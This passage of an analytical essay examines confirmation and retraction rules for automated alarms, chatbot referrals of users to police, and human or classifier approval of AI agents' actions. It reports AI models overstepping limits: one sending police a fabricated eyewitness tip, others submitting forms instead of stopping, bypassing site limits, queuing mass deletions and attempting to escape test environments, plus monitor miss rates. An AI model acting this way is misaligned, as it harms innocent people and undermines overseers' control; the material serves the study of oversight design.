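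The retraction should go to the same people as the alarm, through the same channels. The FCC recommends this for public alerts, with social media and the press as additions. After a phone alert has reached almost everyone, a Twitter post correcting it reaches only the people who happen to look. Social media is still worth using first if it is faster. Hawaii's posts were late but still came 25 minutes before the phone retraction.

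Sending a cancellation through the same channel as the alert isn't always enough. At Kenwood, both went to the principal's phone as texts, and the principal missed the cancellation. If there are only a few recipients, the system can require each one to acknowledge the cancellation, and somebody can phone anyone who hasn't done so within a minute. Anyone who has passed the alarm on also has to pass on the retraction, because the system has no record of whom they told.

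**Each alarm should have one current status.** A text message can't change after it arrives, so a recipient may be looking at an alert that has already been cancelled. A link to a live page avoids this if the page shows "unreviewed", "confirmed" or "cancelled" beside the picture, with the time and the name of whoever decided. At Kenwood, the principal opened a link to the video at about the time the status mattered most. If the screen had shown "cancelled, 7.06pm" across the image, zooming in would not have hidden it. The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.

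People who never received the original alert, such as police dispatchers, also need access to the alarm's status. Each alarm should therefore have its own number that a caller can quote. The lack of such identifiers contributed to the duplicate alerts in Los Angeles.

An agency should name the person who may retract an alert. Hawaii's agency knew at 8.10 that there was no missile, and somebody with clear authority and a prepared message could have told the public by about 8.11. This person should be a duty officer who is always present, with a named substitute. The person who sent the alert shouldn't be the only one who can retract it, because they may be confused, as in Hawaii, or reluctant to admit a mistake.

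A wrong retraction can be worse than a false alarm, since it may bring people out of shelter during an attack. The officer should therefore first check with the source of the alarm, which is the military command for a missile alert and whoever reviewed the image for a camera alert. In Hawaii this check took about three minutes. A second approver adds some protection. But Hawaii's new rule requires two officers for every alert, and if it also covers corrections, an absent colleague could delay the next correction.

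The last safeguard is a check just before anyone uses force. Before police confront a person because of an automated alarm, the dispatcher should look up the alarm's status or phone the reviewers. This need not slow the response, because the officers can be driving in the meantime. At Kenwood, the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's call, and the reviewers had reached their decision long before that. The precinct could have prevented the search by asking about the alarm's status.

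If nobody answers, the officers should continue, but they should know that the alarm came from a camera and that nobody has reviewed it. They should also get the picture on the way. Kenwood's officers saw the image, and WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that they doubted it. If the reviewers have cancelled the alarm, an officer can still stop by and talk to the pupils, but the alarm no longer justifies drawing a gun. A cancelled camera alert shouldn't delay the response to a separate report from someone who has seen a weapon.

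## Reporting chatbot users who may be planning violence

Companies that run AI chatbots scan conversations for signs that a user may hurt somebody, and they sometimes tell the police. At Kenwood, officers could search Taki Allen and see at once that he had no gun, but a chatbot alarm is a prediction about what a user may do days or months later, so it can be impossible to tell even afterwards whether it was false. A user who never attacks anyone may never have been dangerous, or may have dropped a plan because the police came.

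### From a flagged conversation to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's review process for ChatGPT. Software looks for warning signs in what users write and how they behave. When it flags an account, trained staff read the exchange along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They may dismiss the alarm, ban the account or escalate the case to a deeper investigation, which rates the risk against structured criteria. The company notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

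Referral to the police is therefore always *confirm first*. This order makes sense because OpenAI can lift a ban on appeal but can't take back what it has told the police. Waiting for confirmation matters little if an attack is months away, but it could be fatal if the user plans to act that night. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who can't keep up with the disturbing messages. A team that far behind needs a separate queue for possible threats to life.

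### Judging what is credible and imminent

A reviewer can usually tell from the text alone whether a user broke the rules and should be banned, but a referral depends on what the user will do next. To call a threat credible, the reviewer has to judge whether the user means it and could carry it out, without meeting or questioning them. A novelist, an angry teenager and a future attacker could all type the same words, and because attackers are rare, most people who type them will be harmless.

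Some users also disguise what they are doing. One plaintiff suing over the Tumbler Ridge shooting alleges that ChatGPT advised the shooter to present violent prompts as fiction, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*. Other users may pose as someone else and make threats so that armed police raid that person's home. Al-Sibai raises this possibility, known as "swatting", in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*.

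The word "imminent" causes a different problem, because people planning an attack may never mention a date. OpenAI now acknowledges that they may not discuss the target or the weapon either. Taken literally, the word also excludes the early referrals that would give police the most time to investigate.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at her former school before killing herself (Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026)). About 25 other people were injured. Ten days later, the public learned that OpenAI had banned her eight months before the attack without telling the police (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass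 Shooting* (2026)).

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that an automated system had detected the user's account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. The company banned the account but didn't find "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for referral. O'Leary added that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the same account if it discovered it today.

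So the detector worked, but people did not pass on its warning, and who made that decision is disputed. The plaintiff in the EconoTimes report alleges that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the Canadian police and that somebody rejected the recommendation twice. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that British Columbia blames the chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders, while other plaintiffs blame the company's global affairs team. OpenAI denies that Altman was involved or that it was protecting its image or valuation. No court has ruled on these claims.

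If the investigators did recommend a referral, it needed two approvals, the second from executives who had a reason to refuse. They would face bad publicity for reporting a customer, but the risk of an attack fell on strangers. Whoever is right about June 2025, staff responsible for a company's reputation shouldn't be able to veto a referral.

A later failure was in the software. OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return missed Van Rootselaar's second account, which the company found only after her name became public. If the company bans someone it considers too dangerous to serve but makes no referral, nobody may be watching that person.

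### How far hindsight supports a lower threshold

OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the account is useful evidence. O'Leary wrote that work on the new criteria had begun "several months ago", which suggests that OpenAI didn't write them to fit this case. But the company applied them to the account after the shooting, when almost any violent message would look like a warning.

If the new criteria were in force before February, OpenAI might have caught the case by applying them to accounts it had already banned. O'Leary doesn't mention any such check in the letter. A company that lowers its reporting threshold should review the cases that narrowly missed the old one, since some of those users may still be planning violence.

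It is harder to say what the reviewers should have seen in June 2025. In its December 2026 motion to dismiss the lawsuits, OpenAI argues that more than 10,000 messages contained no reference to the school or to any plaintiff. It also points out that ChatGPT declined more than 1,800 of the shooter's prompts and urged her to seek professional help more than 500 times. But 1,800 refusals could also be a reason to look harder at a user, and the totals don't show how much of this happened before the ban. The plaintiff alleges that the last exchange, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing", took place on the day of the attack, so reviewers in June could not have seen it.

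Outsiders may soon be able to judge for themselves. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). In December a federal judge in California ordered their release, with some details about weapons and explosives removed.

Even a complete record of one attacker can't show how many harmless people write similar things. The value of a lower threshold depends on how many real attackers are among the *additional* referrals. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company refers 100 users, two of whom would otherwise attack someone. With a lower threshold, it would refer 1,000 users, including four future attackers, so the extra 900 referrals would include two attackers. If police prevent three in ten of the attacks they hear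 about, the change prevents 0.6 attacks and adds 898 mistaken referrals, or about 1,500 for each attack prevented.

If only deaths count and each attack would kill eight people, the lower threshold saves lives overall unless more than about one in 190 mistaken referrals leads to a death. If each attack would kill one person, that limit falls to about one in 1,500. The case for referring more people is strong on these figures, but it would fail if only one extra referral in 100,000 concerned a real attacker, because the company would then make more than 330,000 mistaken referrals for each attack prevented.

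The estimate that police prevent three in ten attacks is also a guess. A referral in June 2025 would have reached police eight months before the shooting, but they might have had no known target and no crime to charge anyone with. They could have compared the chats with their own records, which OpenAI's reviewers couldn't do. That is a good argument for treating police as a further check, but it doesn't show that they would have stopped the shooting.

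### What the referral figures show

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. It said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges.

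One report concerned a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. That means he was arrested around 20 June, so this referral can't be one of the 200. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The other report was about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

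The Brazilian case shows how hard it is to measure *p* here, because we can't tell from the absence of an attack whether the man was planning a murder. If he was, the referral may have saved a child's life, but if he wasn't, he lost 54 days of freedom.

The total still limits how much harm mistaken referrals can do. If OpenAI's criteria in the third quarter were at least as flexible as those O'Leary described, a threshold low enough to catch the Tumbler Ridge account produced only about 200 referrals in three months. Even if nearly all were mistaken, preventing one attack every two years or so would match the ratio of 1,500 to one in the invented example. The present threshold therefore looks defensible, but there is little evidence here about whether to lower it further, since the next 200 users referred would probably be less dangerous than the first.

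OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of child sexual exploitation to the American clearing house for such reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. That is roughly 300 times as many per quarter as its police referrals for violence. An illegal image is itself the offence, and software can match it against known files, whereas a violent message is only evidence of what the user might do.

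Anthropic also refers users to police, though it doesn't appear to have published a total. In one case, its software flagged a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, who had allegedly told its chatbot, Claude, that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. An employee read the chats, the company judged the threat credible, and police arrested her. She faces a felony charge for making a written threat, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). The sheriff said she admitted using Claude like a "diary".

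OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". To be useful, each report would need to include how many accounts software flagged, how many people reviewed and how many the company referred to police, along with what police found in each case. OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing any of those counts.

### Whether the law requires a warning

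OpenAI argues that it had no legal duty to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. It contrasts itself with a psychotherapist whose patient "makes a serious threat against a readily identifiable person", as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports. The contrast is partly fair, because a therapist knows the patient and can ask follow-up questions. If the messages named no plaintiff and no school, a therapist might not have had a duty to warn either.

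The plaintiffs want the court to hold OpenAI responsible anyway, and British Columbia is also seeking an order to change how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. The court will hear OpenAI's motion on 11 February 2027.

If a new duty to report meant that a company could be sued for every attack it failed to report but not for a mistaken referral, its cheapest policy would be to report almost everyone its software flagged. A better rule would also make the company liable for careless referrals, while protecting those it made in good faith after a proper review.

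### The case against reporting more users

Supporters of earlier referral can argue that nobody else had seen the warning in June 2025, and that a mistaken police visit is usually easier to recover from than a school shooting. But when OpenAI described its referral policy in 2025, many of the people Al-Sibai quotes objected to sending armed officers, who may have little training in calming people down, to someone in a mental health crisis. Their objection is serious because such a visit can end in the death of someone who was never going to hurt anybody.

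How a chatbot company writes the referral affects that risk, because a report can become more alarming as people pass it on, as the Kenwood alert did. The company should send the police the relevant exchange, including the chatbot's replies, and state plainly what it doesn't know, such as whether the user has a gun. Officers can then check their records or phone first, if there is time.

The privacy objection applies to far more people than the 200 or so referred each quarter, because the software scans everyone and staff read many conversations that don't result in a referral. Staff would read more private conversations if the detection threshold were lowered, but a lower referral threshold affects only users whose conversations somebody has already read. In the Tumbler Ridge case, staff had already read the conversations, so a referral would have caused little further loss of privacy beyond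 disclosure to the police. O'Leary also promised to reassess the detection thresholds, and lowering those needs much stronger evidence.

Critics also predicted that monitoring would expand, and it has. OpenAI's investigators once looked mainly for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and weren't yet searching for psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The company now looks for distress and possible violence too. Each addition had a reasonable purpose, but so would many later ones. Publishing the categories that can lead to a referral would at least make further expansion visible.

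Some users may stop confiding in a chatbot that might report them. Altman has called for conversations with ChatGPT to be as private as those with a therapist, lawyer or doctor, and a public defender quoted by Al-Sibai worried about lawyers who use AI to read evidence about crimes. If a person with violent thoughts stops typing them, they won't see the chatbot's advice to get help, and reviewers won't see the warning. No one knows how many people would react this way. People who want to avoid monitoring can also switch to another chatbot, and the most determined attackers are probably the most likely to switch.

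### Responses short of calling the police

A company can do several things before it involves the police, and each needs its own threshold.

| Response | Who decides | Main harm if the user is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse or give a safer answer | Software | An unanswered question |
| End the chat or pause the account | Software | Temporary loss of the service |
| Ban the account | Human reviewers | Loss of the account, subject to appeal |
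| Alert a teenager's parents to acute distress | Software and human reviewers | Exposure of something private |
| Refer to the police | Human reviewers, after an investigation | A police visit, or arrest |

OpenAI announced the second of these in October 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on seriously harming someone, and the company may pause the account if this happens repeatedly (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026)). Acting without a reviewer is reasonable here because a mistake does little harm and is easy to undo. But ending the chat also removes the chance to calm the person down, and a determined user can open another account, as Van Rootselaar did.

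The threshold for telling someone close to the user can be lower than for calling the police. Suppose a mistaken message to a parent does a twentieth of the harm of a mistaken police referral, and messaging parents prevents a third as many attacks as referrals do. A message is then justified once the chance of a real attack reaches about a seventh of the level that would justify a referral.

Parents who link their account to a teenager's can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them if its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. OpenAI says it shares only what parents need to keep the teenager safe. Since July 2026, it has also told them when it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. None of these measures existed in June 2025, when Van Rootselaar may still have been 17, and they would have helped only if a parent had linked the accounts.

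The distress alerts may also be unreliable. A campaign group posed as children in crisis and found that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The users were simulated, and it is unclear whether the software missed the crises or reviewers dismissed them. Still, alerts that rarely arrive could be worse than no alerts, because parents who expect them may watch their children less closely.

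OpenAI said in April 2026 that it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact, whom it could notify if the user seemed to need support. Because users choose the contact in advance, the feature avoids much of the privacy objection. It is better suited to distress than to planned violence, since someone preparing an attack has little reason to name a person who might stop it.

The contact could also be the target. Van Rootselaar's first victims were her mother and stepbrother, and the Brazilian farmer allegedly planned to kill his son. A message could warn a relative in time, or it could start a confrontation with someone who is armed. Before sending it, a reviewer should check whether the user has written anything hostile about that relative or others in the household. If so, the reviewer should refer the case to the police or a crisis team that can contact the family safely.

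## Confirmation before AI agents act

An AI agent can do harm directly, because it can run commands, delete files, submit forms and spend money. Many agents therefore stop before certain actions and ask a person to approve them. This is a form of *confirm first*, but the errors have different effects. Wrongly approving an action lets the agent do damage, and wrongly refusing one holds up useful work. Waiting usually does little harm, for example when a spreadsheet arrives ten minutes late. Asking mainly uses up the reviewer's attention, so an approval rule needs to cover only the few actions that deserve it.

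### Which actions need approval

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a research prototype from Microsoft whose agent browses the web, writes code and handles files for a user. Its developers gave every type of action one of three labels:

| Label | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Never irreversible | Scrolling a page | The action runs at once |
| Maybe irreversible | Clicking a button | A language model decides whether to ask the user |
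| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | The user approves or refuses |

The middle label exists because a click could open a menu or buy a plane ticket. For actions with this label, a separate language model reads the proposed action and the history of the task. If the action is irreversible or could have a harmful or significant effect, including on other people, the model asks the user to confirm it. The model is also instructed to ask when unsure.

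Irreversibility alone would be a poor test of whether an agent should ask for confirmation. Permanently deleting a duplicate photo is irreversible but hardly matters. A user can take down a post that reveals somebody's address, but other people may already have copied it.

Forms are a hard case because the model's instructions require approval for submitting a form but not for typing an ordinary search query, and a search box is also a form. To the agent, both are a text field with a button. They differ in who receives the text and what the recipient will do with it. A search engine returns results, but police may send out a detective in response to a tip submitted online. A hotel booking with free cancellation falls between these cases, because the user can withdraw it, but only until a deadline.

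Users also disagree about which actions should need approval. When 12 people tried Magentic-UI on tasks such as ordering a pizza, six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to the shopping cart, while two others preferred more approvals than strictly necessary. Several wanted to approve payments, and nobody objected. Asking once, at payment, with the whole order on the screen, would protect the user just as well as asking about each item. Four people also wanted a third option besides approving and refusing, which seems right because a user will often want the action with one detail changed.

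### A false murder tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 an AI agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it sells to businesses, by having it make up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about the murder and included a police form for tips. Claude wrote on the form that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area at the time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The page did not describe the killer, and Claude had not seen anyone.

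Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The company acknowledged that this didn't rule out submitting forms. A model could easily take "destructive" to mean deleting data, and so not apply it to a false witness statement, even though such a statement could lead detectives to investigate an innocent person. Magentic-UI's instructions would have covered this case better because they mention form submission explicitly and don't rely on the agent to recognise that its own message is harmful.

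An approval rule also requires someone for the agent to ask, and this test was automated. If an agent working alone gets no answer before the request times out, it should normally leave the form unsent. In this test, that would have left Anthropic with one unfinished example task.

The software that holds the form back should be separate from the agent, because an agent that is supposed to stop may still carry on. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions another case in which an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping just before submission. Separate software can prevent this by locking the submit button.

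The retraction was slow. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the company told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police then searched their records and found the tip marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

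Better monitoring would have shortened the 72 days. The nine days are harder to excuse, because a retraction needs only a few lines identifying the tip and saying it is false. A full explanation can follow. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as "minimal". That is true of the tip, but only because a spam filter happened to catch it. Each day of delay would have mattered if a detective had been working on it.

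Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This is workable in a test, where a copy of a website may serve almost as well as the real one. But an agent that books travel for customers needs live web access, so the approval rule has to work there.

### Letting software approve the actions

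A second AI model can approve or block each action instead of a person. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask its users before running commands or changing files. In August 2026 the company began switching most individual and team customers to "auto mode", in which software makes these decisions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which of the agent's actions auto mode checks. Reading and searching files can't change anything, so the agent does both without a check. It can also edit files inside the user's project, because the user can review and reverse those edits. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one. The classifier looks for actions that could destroy data, send it outside the organisation, weaken security or interfere with other people's work. It receives the user's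 messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent learns why and looks for a safer way to do the job, usually without involving a person. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code asks the user. If it is running where there is no user to ask, it stops.

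The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter flags any action that looks doubtful, and the model then reasons more carefully about those actions. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. However, adding the second stage also meant that the classifier missed more of the actions it should have caught. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. With so few cases, the true figure for the full process could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

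If 10 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous (an invented figure), the fast filter alone would block about 850 harmless actions and miss fewer than one dangerous one on average. Adding the second stage would cut the harmless actions blocked to about 40 but let through roughly one more dangerous action. The second stage is therefore worth adding if a dangerous action does less harm than about 800 unnecessary blocks. An unnecessary block usually means the agent has to try again, so the second stage makes sense for work on a single programmer's laptop, but much less sense where a dangerous action could erase a company's customer records.

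In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, doesn't give permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic hasn't found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The person who made the request knows what they meant, so a human reviewer could settle this question in seconds, provided they read it.

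### When to interrupt a long task

A user can approve every individual action without knowing whether the work as a whole is going well. An agent filling a shopping cart may make an early mistake that spoils everything after it, even though no single step is dangerous. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) model when the agent should pause so that the user can look at its progress.

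The researchers first watched eight people supervise real agents. Seven disliked checking only at the end. One said of having to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself". When the result was wrong, people typically reviewed the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake, explained the correction and waited while the agent redid the rest.

The model turns this pattern into an expected time. Suppose the user has confirmed the work up to step *i* of *N*, and the next check will come after step *j*. Once the agent makes a mistake, the model treats every later step as wrong too. If each kind of delay takes the same time at every step, the expected time still to be spent on checks and repairs is

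$$E(i,j) = c + P_{ij}\,V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} Q_{im}\,\big[(m-i)d + k + (j-m+1)w + V(m-1)\big]$$

Here *c* is the time the user needs for a check, and *P*<sub>ij</sub> is the chance that every step from *i* + 1 to *j* is right. *Q*<sub>im</sub> is the chance that the first mistake comes at step *m*. In that case the user spends *d* inspecting each step up to the mistake and *k* explaining the correction, and the agent spends *w* redoing each step from *m* to *j*. *V*(*j*) is the expected time from step *j* onwards with the best schedule of later checks. The system always schedules a check at the end, so it works backwards from there to find the best place for each earlier check.

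Suppose a task has eight steps, a check takes 10 seconds, and redoing a step takes 20. If the agent makes a mistake at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. With an extra check after step 4, it redoes only three, which takes 60 seconds. The extra check takes 10 seconds and saves 80 seconds of rework. If the mistake comes at step 7, the same check saves no rework, though the user then has fewer steps to search through.

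Zhou and colleagues tested the model's schedule on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person did each type of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut the average time from 264.7 seconds to 228.9 (13.54%), and 39 people (81%) preferred them. As in the example, the benefit depended on where the mistake was. Tasks with an early mistake took about 29% less time, those with a mistake in the middle took about 2% less, and those with a late mistake took 4.5% more.

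Every task in this comparison contained a mistake, so the average time saved was larger than it would be in ordinary use. When the agent makes no mistake, the extra checks only take time. If they add about 11 seconds, as they did when the mistake came late, this schedule saves time on average only when at least about a quarter of tasks contain a mistake. The simulated agents were designed to make mistakes much more often than that, with error rates per step that imply a mistake in about two-thirds of tasks. For a more reliable agent, the model would schedule fewer checks, which would take less time, but there would also be less time to save.

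The study also doesn't show that the model's timing was better than a simple rule such as checking every four steps. Participants compared it only with a check at the end, so they might have preferred any intermediate check to that. The model assumes that a user who looks at a wrong result will notice the error, but in the earlier sessions with real agents, people failed to identify an existing mistake in 5 of 40 trials.

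The model measures only time, so a system can't use it to decide when to check an action that could do lasting harm. Emailing the wrong person, for example, takes a second and may need no rework. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. A system can use the model to schedule progress checks and a rule like Magentic-UI's to hold back particular actions whenever they come up.

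### Whether people notice a dangerous command

A mandatory check helps only if the reviewer reads what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. During each session, the vendor running the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it didn't run anything dangerous. The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%).

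Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which only one of the two blocked the command, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or auto mode could have stopped a command, together they would have blocked 943, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of those it missed. Because they tended to miss the same commands as auto mode, the testers would have added little protection.

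The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Turan's simulated reviewer got worse in a similar way, but Turan assumed that decline, whereas this one was observed in real people. Some of the drop may be a selection effect, since the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The setting makes the 13.6% a poor estimate of what programmers do at work. The testers weren't risking their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", while real mistakes by an agent often look like sensible steps towards what the user asked for. Those mistakes may be harder for both people and software to catch. Auto mode missed 17%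 of real cases in an earlier evaluation, compared with 11% here.

A larger gap is that the comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked in this study, so it's unclear which was better overall. Auto mode probably didn't do well just by refusing a lot, because it had a low rate of false blocks in the earlier evaluation. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the product and wants customers to let it run longer without interruption.

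Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. This doesn't prove that they have stopped reading them, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. But by Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point either skipped all permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. For users who turn off the requests, the realistic alternative to auto mode is no check at all.

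Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval, the agent had done something seriously harmful that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, and because a model rather than a person judged how much harm each action did.

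People seem to pay more attention to plans than to permission requests. When Claude presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time. Mozannar and colleagues found that people edited plans mainly to add their own preferences, and many of Claude's users may be doing the same. The rejection rate is therefore not a measure of how often users find danger. Still, someone who changes a plan has at least read it, so a plan is a better place for an important question than a permission request that follows dozens of others.

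### Why production changes still need a person

Despite these results, Anthropic advises users to review an agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. This advice is consistent with the testers catching so little, because they were answering a stream of routine requests, while a production change can be a rare event that a reviewer expects and prepares for.

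The possible loss is also far greater. In one session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop programs across about 2,000 containers and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. If a classifier misses one dangerous command in nine, as it did in the experiment, an organisation can't rely on it alone for commands like these.

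How much a human reviewer helps depends on how carefully they look. If the classifier misses 11% of dangerous production changes, a reviewer who catches 60% of those (an invented figure) reduces the misses to 4.4%. One who catches only 5%, as the testers did, reduces them to about 10.5%, which hardly justifies the interruption.

An organisation that wants reviewers to consider these requests carefully should keep them rare and separate from the routine ones. The agent could first present a plan naming the systems and data it will change and how to restore them. After the reviewer approves the plan, software could allow the listed commands and stop the agent if it tries anything else. The approval request should describe the effect as well as the command, because many people who would approve a line of code out of habit would stop if they read that it will permanently delete 40,000 customer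 records.

For production changes, an organisation can also skip the classifier's second stage, which clears most of what the fast filter flags, and send every flagged action to a person. This makes sense if a false block does little harm and a miss could be disastrous. Someone running thousands of commands a day would get far too many requests, but for a team that makes 20 production changes a week, a filter that flagged 8.5% of harmless ones would add only about two requests a week.

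Even when a person must confirm an agent's actions, what the agent can do still needs to be limited. An agent that can only read the customer database can't delete it, even if the reviewer approves the deletion.

### Isolating a computer that may have been hacked

The same choice arises when security software detects signs that an intruder controls a computer. The software can isolate the computer by cutting its network connection, so that the intruder can't use it to reach other machines, or it can wait for an analyst to confirm the alarm. Isolation can be quick to reverse, so it is a good candidate for *act, then check*.

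Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors the company's own AI models during testing for attempts to break out of the test environment or unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. A false alarm interrupts one test, while waiting for a person to approve the block could let the model reach outside systems.

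The earlier condition for acting before checking gives a rough answer for an office computer. Suppose one alarm in five is true, and an analyst who takes 30 minutes to respond would approve 95% of true alarms and 10% of false ones. Isolating the computer first is then better if an intruder's extra half-hour would do at least four times as much harm as cutting off a harmless computer for half an hour. This condition is easily met for an ordinary laptop, because isolation costs one employee half an hour of work, while an intruder might copy files or steal passwords that open other machines.

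The speed of an attack matters mainly relative to how fast the analyst can respond. A 30-minute check does little harm if an intruder needs a day to get from the first computer to anything valuable. If the intruder needs only ten minutes, *confirm first* is hardly better than doing nothing, because most of the damage is done before the analyst approves a response.

A wrongful shutdown can be much worse on a shared system. If the software isolates the server that handles card payments for a chain of shops, every till may stop working. If it isolates a hospital's medication records, nurses may not know what to give a patient. The same condition applies, but half an hour offline does hundreds of times more harm, and most of that harm may occur in the first few minutes. For these machines, the software could immediately take a smaller step, such as blocking the suspicious account or the connection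 to an unknown address, and call an analyst to decide on any further action. The analyst should have a deadline, and each system should have its own timeout rule.

*Act, then check* also depends on someone being available to undo the action. If no analyst works at night, a server that the software isolates by mistake at 11pm may stay offline for ten hours instead of half an hour. An organisation without night staff should therefore either pay for an on-call analyst or limit automatic isolation at night to machines that nobody needs before morning.

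A faulty update to the detector might also falsely flag every computer in a company within minutes, and isolating them all would do more damage than most intruders would. Limiting how many machines the software can isolate without approval would contain the mistake, but it would also help a real attack that spreads quickly. One compromise is to let the software keep isolating ordinary laptops but require a person's approval for each additional server after a set number. The approval request should mention any recent change to the detector, since the person would need to check that first.

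## Testing the rule and changing it

AI cameras already watch for wildfires in much of the American West, and people check the alarms. California's cameras take a picture every two minutes, and software looks for changes such as drifting smoke, according to KESQ, a television station. *AI Cameras Catch Fires Early*, in the Santa Barbara Independent, reports that all 21 of the state fire agency's command centres receive the alarms and that trained staff review every one. This is an example of *confirm first*, but a complete rule must also cover what happens when nobody responds to an alarm.

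### A rule for an invented wildfire camera

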